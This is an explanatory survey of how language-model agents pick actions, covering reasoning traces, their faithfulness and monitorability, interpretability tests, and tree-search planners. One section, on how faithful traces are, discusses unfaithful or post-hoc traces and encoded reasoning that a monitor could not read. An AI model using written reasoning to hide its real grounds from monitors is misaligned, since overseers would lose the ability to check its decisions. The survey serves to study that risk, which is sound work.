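# How language-model agents choose actions, and what their written reasoning shows about the choice

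## What happens between an agent's observation and its action?

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network that continues text, and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. On each turn the model receives an observation, such as a user's request or the contents of a file, and outputs an action, such as a command, a move in a game or a call to an outside tool. Most current agents write some reasoning before they act. This text, called the trace or chain of thought, often lists several options, compares them and ends with a decision. It reads like an account of how the agent chose the action. Researchers disagree about how accurately it describes what the system computes between the observation and the action.

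### Tokens, passes and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This computation is called a forward pass. It runs through a stack of layers, and each layer sends the next a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single pass involves billions of computations, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) point out in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, and leads to only one token. The surrounding program picks that token by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and starts the next pass. A trace of two hundred words therefore takes a few hundred passes.

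Some information survives from pass to pass. In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for a new token can use the activations of earlier tokens, but only those from layers below the one it has reached. A result that first appears in a high layer can therefore reach the low layers again only by being written as a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the text, which then serves as working memory. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) similarly describes hidden computation becoming public text that later passes can reuse or ignore.

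### How agents came to write before acting

Writing out reasoning before answering began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed worked examples, usually eight, before a question. Each example included its intermediate steps, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the share of correct answers more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing.

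Two of the controls that Wei and colleagues ran help explain why chain-of-thought prompting worked. In one, the model wrote only a row of dots before answering, which gave it more forward passes but no written reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered and that they had to come first. The result with dots no longer holds in general, since many of the 13 recent models that Baherwani and colleagues tested do gain from meaningless filler. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

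*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from answers to actions, and most agents now run a loop derived from its design. At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of all observations and actions so far. It draws its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action given that record. ReAct adds any piece of language to the set of possible actions, so a thought also counts as an action. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation; it only lengthens the context on which later steps depend.

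Yao and colleagues gave the model PaLM-540B three actions for answering questions using Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. They compared this agent with one whose prompt had the same examples without the thoughts. The thoughts raised accuracy from 25.7 to 27.4 per cent on HotpotQA, which requires combining several passages, and from 58.9 to 60.9 per cent on Fever, which requires checking claims. The gap was much wider in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71 per cent of games and the best without them in 45 per cent. Agents without thoughts tended to lose track of the state of the house or fail to break the goal into subgoals.

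The paper also claimed that people could inspect the traces to understand the basis of the agent's decisions. The experiments support only the weaker claim that agents do better when their prompts contain reasoning, and the source of that improvement is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and finds no contribution from interleaving thoughts with actions.

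Developers have since moved from prompting to training. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before it answers or acts. Typically, the training program samples many traces with their answers, checks the answers, and adjusts the network to make sequences with correct answers more likely. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that this procedure does not guarantee that the trace itself is correct. The trace's readability comes partly from other steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had only the reinforcement learning, tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces, and the company added further data and filtering for the released R1 to curb this. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in not supervising the trace directly, because a trace that is not rewarded for looking good is less likely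 to be shaped to look good, and may contain things that training has removed from the final output.

### One episode, step by step

A hypothetical agent that helps with someone's correspondence has three tools: search_mail, read_calendar and ask_user. The user wants to know what time Friday's flight leaves.

1. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools and the user's question. All of this is text.
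2. The model runs a forward pass over the prompt, which leaves activations at every layer for every token. These are internal. They may already favour one of the tools, and nobody could tell from reading the prompt.
3. The program samples a trace, token by token: "The airline's confirmation will have the exact time. The calendar may only have the date. Search the mail first." The trace is text, though each word in it came out of a pass whose workings are internal.
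4. The model now has to name a tool. Suppose each name is a single token and the probabilities are 0.90 for search_mail, 0.08 for read_calendar and 0.02 for ask_user. The program draws search_mail, and further passes supply the search terms. The finished call is text, while the probabilities are internal.
5. The program recognises the call and runs the search. Only here does anything happen outside the model. An e-mail with a departure time of 14:10 comes back, joins the context as the next observation, and the loop begins again.

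The full log contains the prompt, the trace, the call and the e-mail. It omits the activations and the tokens that were not chosen at each step, unless the operator stores them separately. The same trace can also lead to different actions. With these probabilities, sampling ten times from the end of the trace would produce, on average, nine mail searches and one call to another tool.

Users often see less than the log contains, because several commercial systems show them only a summary of the trace. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 hides its intermediate tokens and sometimes offers a cleaned-up summary, while DeepSeek's R1 prints the whole sequence. A summary is a separate text from the trace, so evidence that traces are reliable would not automatically apply to it.

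We can describe how the agent got from the question to search_mail in several ways. One is as a search, in which the agent or the program around it lists possible actions, estimates where each would lead and takes the best. A tree search does this explicitly and stores a record for every candidate, whereas the trace above shows at most a similar comparison in words.

If choosing an action is viewed as generation, the model continues its context, producing any options and subgoals on the way to the action. Which candidates it generates then matters most, because an agent cannot pick a tool call that it never generates.

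Choosing an action can be treated as probabilistic inference, with the reasoning trace as an intermediate variable between context and action. The probability of an action is then a sum over every trace the model might have written, where each term is the probability of the trace multiplied by the probability of the action given that trace and the context. The log contains only one sampled trace, and many others could have led to the same call.

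### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

The question "Is the trace accurate?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing people find the interpretation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people trust it when they shouldn't.

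They therefore argue that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

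Jacovi and Goldberg also expected every explanation to fail a strict test, because an explanation approximates a process and so loses information about it. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which could differ between models, tasks and even individual inputs. Their argument covers all kinds of explanations, including those that a separate component writes after the decision. A trace differs from these because it comes before the action and the passes that select the action take it as input, so it can be part of the process it appears to describe.

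Monitorability is a more practical notion. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions from the agent's output. The monitor can be a person or another model. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, so even a perfectly faithful trace in French is unmonitorable if the monitor cannot read French.

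Conversely, a trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe an agent that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the product can easily follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning that the output required). In the flight episode, a reader who predicts a mail search from the trace will usually be right, so the trace has good monitorability for this one property. This doesn't show whether the remark about the calendar influenced the call.

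### Three readings of a trace

The most natural reading is that the model uses the trace to work out what it could not work out in one pass, and that the action depends on the result. The transformer's structure supports this reading for hard problems, because long serial computations have to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand the text by default, because models learn to use language from human writing, though they note that this is true of current models and may not last. The argument about serial computation also has little force for easy choices, such as picking a mail search over a calendar lookup, which a single pass could easily make.

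A trace may instead rationalise a choice already made. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is guaranteed. They note that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it, so the trace's earlier place in the log does not show that it influenced the action. If the activations at the end of the prompt had already determined the choice of search_mail, the three sentences about confirmations and calendars would have played no part in it. Those sentences could still be true, and could even happen to match the model's actual grounds for the choice, which is why Lanham and colleagues do not equate post-hoc reasoning with unfaithful reasoning.

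The remaining possibility is that the trace may help the model without meaning what it appears to say. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the tokens improve the answer, but that readers have no good reason to treat them as steps of an argument, and that an "aha" in the text need not mark a sudden insight. Part of the support comes from small models in controlled settings. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that transformers trained on corrupted traces, with steps unrelated to the problem, performed about as well as those trained on correct ones. It is less clear how far this result applies to large models that were first trained on human prose.

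*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a trace could help like this. In encoded reasoning, the words carry information under a private convention, so paraphrasing them would destroy the information. In internalised reasoning, the words are filler, and the model computes in its activations while it writes them.

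Different parts of the same trace can call for different interpretations. An agent might settle on a tool at once, justify the choice for two sentences, and then do real arithmetic on a date. Doubts about the written reasoning also don't extend to the action, because the outside world fixes what a tool call means. A call to search_mail searches the mail, whatever happened in the network beforehand. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this when they exempt tool calls from their argument.

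### Four tests and what they can establish

Each reading leads to a different prediction. If the agent's trace carries out the computation, changing the sentence about the calendar should sometimes change the call. If the trace is a rationalisation, the call should be predictable before the agent writes the first word of the trace. If the trace helps for reasons other than its meaning, other text of the right length or form might work as well. Researchers test these predictions with four kinds of experiment.

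A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers learned from examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For the mail agent, a researcher would record h at the end of the prompt in several thousand episodes, label each with the tool the agent went on to call, and fit the probe. If the probe then predicts the tool in new episodes, the activations contain information about the call before the trace begins. Some of that information may simply reflect the question. If questions about flights nearly always lead to a mail search, a classifier given only the question would predict the tool just as well, so the researcher needs to compare the probe with such a classifier.

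A probe can decode information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In tests on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that removing internal features that only the probe relied on changed the model's top prediction in 0 per cent of cases. Removing features that only the model's output relied on changed it in 100 per cent of cases and left the probe's score almost intact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that the probe and the model share some features, and that removing these changes the output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only features.

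These results weaken an older assumption, described in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a simple linear probe finds features the model uses and only more complex probes risk finding unused ones. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is absent. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to decode a model's final answer from points along its trace. Linear probes did hardly better than chance, but a probe that pooled activations across many tokens succeeded.

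Researchers can use **steering** to test for cause. They add a vector v to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, and see whether the action changes. Often v comes from a probe or from the average difference in activations between two kinds of episode. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) combines decoding and steering to study answers fixed in advance. If adding a "calendar" direction makes the mail agent call read_calendar, that direction can influence the call. It is harder to tell whether the agent relies on that direction without the intervention, because a large α may move the activations outside their normal range, and the added vector may affect the action indirectly. Baherwani and colleagues, who used a related method of copying activations from one run into another, similarly caution that early activations may redirect later computation without containing the useful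 intermediate result.

In **forced answering**, the researcher cuts the trace short and makes the model choose at once. Lanham and colleagues did this after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and counted how often the early answer matched the one after the full trace. Boppana and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each answer option at the cut. The method shows what the model would do if it had to stop there, but not that it had already decided. The demand for an answer is new text that the model would not have written at that point, and a decision could form during the few extra passes needed to process it. Some agreement is also due to chance, since a guess among three equally likely tools would match the final call a third of the time.

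**Text intervention.** The researcher removes, edits, replaces or resamples part of the trace and checks whether the action changes. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text and swapped it for dots, each variant aimed at a different way in which a trace could be unfaithful. Liu and colleagues turn the effect into a score. Let p be the probability of the original answer after the full trace, and q its probability when the model must answer without one. Their measure of necessity is

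(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

The score is near 0 when the trace makes no difference and approaches 1 as q falls towards zero. If the mail agent's probability of calling search_mail dropped from 0.90 to 0.30 without the trace, the score would be about 0.84. When the probability starts near 1, even a small drop gives a high score. A drop from 0.99 to 0.95 gives 0.67, although the agent would make the same call almost every time.

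If editing the written reasoning changes the action, the text influenced the action, but not necessarily through its meaning. The edited text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which is how Lanham and colleagues explain the cases where replacing the reasoning with dots lowered accuracy. If the action stays the same, the model may not have used the text, or the edit may have blocked one process and the model reached the same action through another. Lanham and colleagues don't treat any of their tests as conclusive, and they intend each one to rule out a single kind of failure.

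The tests can also disagree about the same traces. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, collected traces that never mentioned a hint in the prompt, although the hint had changed the model's answer. A common test counts such traces as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests, one that replaces the trace with dots and one that makes the model unlearn single reasoning steps. In some models, more than half of the traces passed one of these. They argue that many such omissions are a form of incompleteness, because a distributed computation unavoidably loses detail when it is put into a few sentences. The two other tests also disagreed with each other. Gemma-3-4b did comparatively well when dots replaced the trace and poorly on unlearning, while Llama-3-8B mostly showed the opposite pattern.

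## How does a tree search choose an action?

In some agents, an ordinary program compares the options. The program keeps a tree in which each node stands for a situation and each branch for a candidate action. It calls the language model when it needs a new candidate or an estimate of how promising a situation is. It follows a fixed rule to decide which branch to extend, when to stop and which action to return. The model usually receives one branch at a time, and its prompt need not mention the others. Anyone can read the rule and check the numbers stored in the tree, so the choice between options is much easier to inspect than in an agent that writes a single reasoning trace.

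### Proposing, evaluating and pruning

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried tree search on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their program divides a solution into three equations and searches one equation at a time.

1. It shows GPT-4 the numbers that remain and asks for possible next equations. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one proposal is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
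2. It asks GPT-4 three times whether each set of leftover numbers can still reach 24. GPT-4 answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program turns the answers into a value.
3. It keeps the five best candidates, drops the rest and goes back to step 1 with each survivor.

The prompt for step 2 encourages the model to look ahead briefly. For example, 5, 5 and 14 pass because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, while 1, 2 and 3 fail because they are too small to reach 24.

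On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 succeeded 4 per cent of the time with one chain of thought and 74 per cent of the time with the tree search. About 60 per cent of the ordinary chains had failed after the first equation, because no solution was possible from there. The tree search can continue from other branches it has kept, but an ordinary chain has no procedure for going back. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain. Sampling 100 separate chains per game, and counting the game as solved if any one was right, gave a success rate of 49 per cent. Those 100 chains cost $0.47 per game and the tree search $0.74.

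Yao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one or both roles. The search solved 64 per cent of games with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 evaluating, 31 per cent with the roles reversed, and 19 per cent with GPT-3.5 in both roles. In this game, good proposals mattered more than good evaluations. The next section is about where candidate actions come from.

Evaluation was a bigger problem in small crosswords. The program followed the most promising word until GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue was impossible to fill, then went back to try another word. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a word even when the grid was correct, for example by taking the obsolete "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the program did worse overall, but it reached the correct grid in four puzzles, three of which it could not solve within 100 steps with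 pruning.

### Monte Carlo tree search with a language model

Tree of Thoughts rates a position by prompting the model to judge how promising it is. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, plays on from the position many times and averages the results, so later results can correct a misleading first one.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models under the name Reasoning via Planning (RAP). One of its tests was Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a planner must rearrange blocks into given stacks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. To simulate moves from a position, the program has to predict the result of each one. It does this with a world model, which is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

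RAP uses the same language model as both the proposer and the world model, with a different prompt for each. As the proposer, the model is given prompt c and produces a distribution over actions, p(a | s, c). As the world model, it is given prompt c′ and produces a distribution over next states, p(s′ | s, a, c′). In Blocksworld, a state is a description in words of where the blocks are. No block moves during the search, so every future in the tree is text the model has generated. Each iteration of the search has four phases.

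1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, which is the present situation, the program follows the branch with the highest score at each level until it reaches a node with no branches yet.
2. **Expansion.** The program adds several candidate actions to that node and has the model predict the state after each.
3. **Simulation.** From one of the new nodes it plays on, taking at each step the candidate with the highest immediate reward, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
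4. **Back-propagation.** It carries the rewards back up the path and updates Q, the estimated future reward, for every action along it.

There are several ways to calculate the reward. For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues combined the log probability the model gave a move with the number of goal conditions met in the predicted state. For logic problems, they asked the model whether a reasoning step was correct and used the probability of the token "Yes". For arithmetic, they sampled several answers to a sub-question and measured how many agreed.

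In Blocksworld, the surrounding program listed the legal moves, so the model only had to rate them and predict their effects. The program also gave a very large reward to any plan that met every goal condition, which ensured that it would choose such a plan. Because the model predicted the final state, a wrong prediction could in principle earn that reward for a plan that would fail with real blocks.

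When LLaMA-33B, a model far weaker than GPT-4, wrote out a plan directly, it solved 17 per cent of two-step problems, 2 per cent of four-step problems and no six-step problems. Sampling ten plans and accepting any correct one hardly helped. With 20 iterations of RAP, it solved 100, 88 and 42 per cent respectively. GPT-4 without search solved 50, 63 and 40 per cent. In one problem that Hao and colleagues describe, the direct plan achieved the second goal first, which blocked the first. The search made the same mistake in its early iterations, then tried other paths and found a plan that worked.

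### Which action the program tries, and which it executes

In the selection phase, RAP scores each action with a rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006:

score = Q + c · √(ln N(parent) / N(child))

N(parent) is the number of times the search has visited the current node, and N(child) is the number of times it has taken the action being scored. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the weight of the second term.

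Suppose a root has ten visits and three possible actions, and c = 1. Action C has the lowest average reward, but the search has tried it only once, so it gets the highest score and the search tries it next. If this second attempt returns a reward of 0, the average for C falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its count rises to 2 and the root's count rises to 11. B then has the highest score.

| Action | Q | Visits | Score at 10 visits | Score after C returns 0 |
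|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.2, then 0.1 | 1, then 2 | 1.72 | 1.19 |

If the program stopped at this point, it might still execute A. The program uses the score to choose where another simulation would be most useful, so the score includes a bonus for uncertainty. That bonus is irrelevant when the agent has to act, so the program makes its final choice by a different rule. Hao and colleagues list three such rules. The program can take the action with the highest Q or the most visited action, both of which are A here. It can also take the path that earned the highest reward in any single iteration, which in their experience often works best.

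This last rule might lead the agent to choose B. Suppose the three visits to B returned 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5, while all six visits to A returned 0.6. The best single path then begins with B. Whether the agent should prefer that path depends on how reliable the 1.0 is. If it came from a reliable checker, the agent has found a working plan and can ignore the two lower rewards. If it came from a noisy estimate, choosing the highest reward mostly selects paths whose estimates happened to be too high.

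Some programs make the final choice partly at random. In searches like that of the game-playing system AlphaZero, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to its visit count raised to some power. With counts of 6, 3 and 2 and a power of 1, A would have a probability of 55 per cent, B 27 per cent and C 18 per cent.

These details affect accuracy even when the model stays the same. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search with the small model Llama2-7B on the math word problems of GSM8K. As the search grew from 6,000–8,000 tokens per problem to 16,000–18,000, accuracy fell from 56.7 to 53.6 per cent. In the failed cases, the program had spent most of its visits on a few actions. The researchers then had it divide each round's visits evenly among the remaining actions and eliminate the worse half, until one was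 left. With this rule and some changes to the sampling, accuracy at the largest budget was 58.4 per cent, without retraining the model.

### Predicted consequences and real ones

A plan from RAP is only as good as the predictions it is based on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey systems that predict the next web page, terminal output or user reply as text. Even strong models are unreliable at this when they are only prompted. After training on recorded transitions, some reach about 99 per cent accuracy for single steps in orderly environments such as the household game ALFWorld, but do much worse in open-ended ones such as shopping sites. Errors also accumulate over multiple steps. If each prediction were right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, a ten-step forecast would be entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time.

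Many agents therefore look just one step ahead. The model proposes a few actions, the world model predicts the immediate result of each, and the agent picks the action whose predicted result scores highest. Li and colleagues cite WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a prompted model to predict results and performs worse the further ahead it looks. Looking one step ahead limits the damage from bad predictions but misses any action whose benefit comes later.

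An agent can also avoid prediction altogether by trying actions out. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) extended ReAct's loop of thoughts and actions into a tree. Each node holds the task, the actions so far and the observations that the real environment returned. The model rates a node only after seeing the latest observation, and the value is

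V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s).

LM(s) is a score that the model writes after reasoning briefly about the node. SC(s) is higher if the model proposed the same action several times, on the assumption that repeated proposals tend to be better. When an attempt fails, the model writes a comment on what went wrong, which the program adds to later prompts.

With GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotpotQA, this search answered 63 per cent correctly, against 32 per cent for ReAct and 38 per cent for the best of many ReAct attempts. Without the model's own score, the search answered 37 per cent correctly. The set-up was generous because the agent was shown whether each answer was right, so the search could continue until it found a correct one. An agent in ordinary use cannot do this. The programming results are better evidence for practical use. The model wrote its own tests, and the researchers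 ran the real tests only after the search had picked the program with the highest value. With GPT-3.5, the search passed on 83.8 per cent of the HumanEval problems, compared with 56.9 per cent for ReAct.

To try out different actions, an agent needs a way to undo them. Zhou and colleagues point out that in many language tasks the program can return to an earlier state by pasting in the earlier text, but they acknowledge that not every environment allows this. The mail agent from the previous section could run search_mail twenty times without harm. If it ran ask_user twenty times, the user would receive twenty questions, and pasting in the earlier text would not undo that. For such actions, the agent must either predict the result or try the action in a copy of the environment.

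### Does outside search still help reasoning models?

The early results came from models that wrote short chains of thought. A reasoning model can write a long trace that compares moves and abandons some of them in a single sequence (a later section examines whether such text works as search). *TSLM* (2026) notes that an outside search needs many separate model calls and a program to coordinate them. To be worth using, the outside search has to offer something that the long trace lacks.

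*Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) tests newer models on Blocksworld. It gives each move a cost and tests planners both with no cost limit and with a limit equal to the minimum cost of solving the problem. Its search builds on RAP but uses a conventional simulator, instead of the language model, to compute the effect of each move. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of steps required.

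| Limit | Planner | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepSeek-R1 alone | 100 | 97 | 84 | 96 | 97 | 95 |
| None | GPT-4.1 alone | 75 | 38 | 40 | 34 | 39 | 36 |
| None | GPT-4.1 with search | 97 | 96 | 76 | 44 | 16 | 4 |
| Tight | DeepSeek-R1 alone | 62 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | GPT-4.1 alone | 57 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | GPT-4.1 with search | 95 | 91 | 71 | 43 | 18 | 6 |

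Without a cost limit, the reasoning model R1 solved nearly every problem on its own, including long problems that earlier models had failed to solve. Search made GPT-4.1 worse on plans of ten or more steps. Zhang and Liu attribute this to the search's preference for low-cost plans, though a search that ran out of iterations before reaching the goal would produce the same pattern. Under the tight limit, R1 solved almost nothing beyond four steps, while the search solved 71 per cent of the six-step problems. The search program could subtract every cost exactly and drop any branch that went over the limit, whereas R1 had to keep track of costs in its text. The experiment did not combine R1 with search, so it doesn't show how much search would have helped R1.

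Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *HyperMCTS*. They ran three models in thinking mode, so that each wrote a reasoning trace, and tested each model in a plain ReAct loop and in several search programs. The models had to produce travel and shopping plans that satisfied every condition. One itinerary scored 93.8 per cent on partial credit but failed because it scheduled the same attraction twice.

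Search helped all three models. Qwen3.6-27B produced fully correct plans in 28.6 per cent of cases with ReAct, 38.8 per cent with Language Agent Tree Search and 40.0 per cent with RAP. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Language Agent Tree Search raised the figure from 27.6 to 39.2 per cent. The tree doesn't account for all of the improvement. Qwen3.5-27B reached 34.2 per cent with a method that has no tree and lets the model try again after written feedback on its failures. This was slightly better than all the older tree searches with that model.

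The paper's new method, HyperMCTS, performed best, reaching 47.3 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B. An ordinary tree treats "flight X, then hotel Y" and "hotel Y, then flight X" as unrelated paths. HyperMCTS also stores the average result for each combination of decisions, regardless of their order, and adds this as a third term to the selection score. Results from one branch can then guide the search in another. Xiao and colleagues call this a heuristic, because a hotel that worked well in several earlier plans may not suit the present one.

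In both studies the program could check something that the model often got wrong, such as a budget or a set of conditions. This fits a broader pattern that *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found across the literature, in which search helps most when there is a reliable test of whether a finished solution is correct, as in mathematics and programming. If the evaluator's scores have little to do with correctness, a longer search finds more wrong solutions with high scores, and accuracy can fall. Search also helps little on easy problems. Another survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), reports cases in which Tree of Thoughts and RAP did worse than a plain chain of thought.

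A tree search can use many tokens. Yao and colleagues estimated that Tree of Thoughts could need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a chain of thought. Successful runs of Language Agent Tree Search on HotpotQA used about 173,000 tokens. If the token limit is low, the search may end without an answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested a Monte Carlo search with Llama-3.1-8B on Math500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. The search reached no final answer on 74 per cent of the problems when limited to 3,000 tokens for each, and on 31 per cent when limited to 10,000.

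Merging similar branches saved tokens but could leave the search with no branches to explore. The merging method that Mahila and colleagues tested used only about 2,000 tokens on average, whether it had 3,000 or 10,000 available, because it had discarded the branches it might have explored with the rest. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, 1,308 searches ended because no branches were left.

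Comparing costs across papers is difficult, since some count only the tokens of the proposing model. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the computation for each problem as roughly

2 · P(policy) · T(policy) + 2 · P(evaluator) · T(evaluator) + C(verification),

where P is a model's number of parameters, T the number of tokens it processes, and C the cost of outside checks such as running tests. By this measure, a search that looks cheap because it makes few proposals may be expensive because a large model judges each of them.

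### What the tree records

Yao and colleagues argued that tree search makes a model's decisions easier to interpret because it produces readable reasoning instead of token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues made a similar claim, and both groups are right about the comparison between options. Suppose the mail agent ran a search that ended with a Q of 0.6 for search_mail and 0.5 for read_calendar, and the program picks the highest Q. The program chose search_mail because 0.6 is greater than 0.5, and no hidden reason could have produced a different choice. The tree is therefore a faithful account of this step in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. One can also change 0.5 to 0.7, apply the rule again and see that the agent would have read the calendar, a calculation that an ordinary trace does not allow.

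How much a stored tree can explain depends on what the program saved. An average of 0.6 could come from six similar results or from a mixture of successes and failures, so checking a choice made by the rule that picks the best single path requires the individual rewards. If the final choice involved sampling, the record must also include the draw. It is harder to work out what would have happened if a value early in the search had been different, because the program would have visited other nodes and someone would have to call the model again to see what it produced there.

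The tree shows that search_mail had a value of 0.6 and which model calls contributed to it, but not how the forward passes in those calls produced their outputs. If the reward was the probability of the token "Yes", there is no written reasoning to read. If the model wrote some reasoning before its score, as in Language Agent Tree Search, each node contains a short trace, which, like any other written reasoning, may be a rationalisation. In the crossword search, the program dropped a branch because GPT-4 had called a clue impossible. A record of the search could include that verdict, but it would not show how the network reached it.

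The tree also leaves out any action that the model never proposed, and even a tree with many branches may contain few distinct actions. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) observe in *SYMPHONY* that repeated samples from one model tend to be very similar, so a search can use its budget on variations of a single idea. They had several different language models take turns proposing actions, and found that this produced more distinct branches at each node and better results. If all five branches in the mail agent's tree are calls to search_mail with slightly different search terms, the program compares five candidates, but none of them uses the calendar.

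## Where do candidate actions and subgoals come from?

An agent decides by proposing actions and then choosing between them. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured the two steps separately for a coding agent. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried to repair each of 270 software bugs eight times, and the agent then picked one repair using tests it had written. At least one of the eight repairs was correct for 46.7 per cent of the bugs, and the agent picked a correct one for 33.5 per cent. The agent therefore failed more often because it had no correct repair to choose (53.3 per cent of the bugs) than because it picked a wrong repair when a correct one was available (13.2 per cent).

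### Scoring a fixed list

The designers of an agent can write down all its possible actions in advance. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, did this for SayCan, which controls a one-armed kitchen robot. They defined 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model, PaLM-540B, doesn't write a plan of its own. At each step, the program goes through the list and obtains two numbers for every skill:

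- p(ℓ | i) is the probability that the language model gives to the description ℓ as the next step, given the instruction i and the steps so far.
- p(c | s, ℓ) is the chance that the robot will complete the skill from its current state s. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates this from what the robot sees.

The program multiplies each skill's two scores and executes the skill with the highest product. It then adds that skill's description to the prompt and scores the list again, repeating until "done" scores highest. Multiplying makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing to the task, as Ahn and colleagues assume.

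Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help, and no sponge is in view. Three of the skills might score as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Skill | Model's probability | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

If the robot relied on the language model alone, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Finding a sponge has the higher product, so the robot does that first. Once it is in front of the sponge, the two numbers for picking it up might rise to 0.80 and 0.85. Their product would be 0.68, the highest of any skill, so the robot would pick up the sponge.

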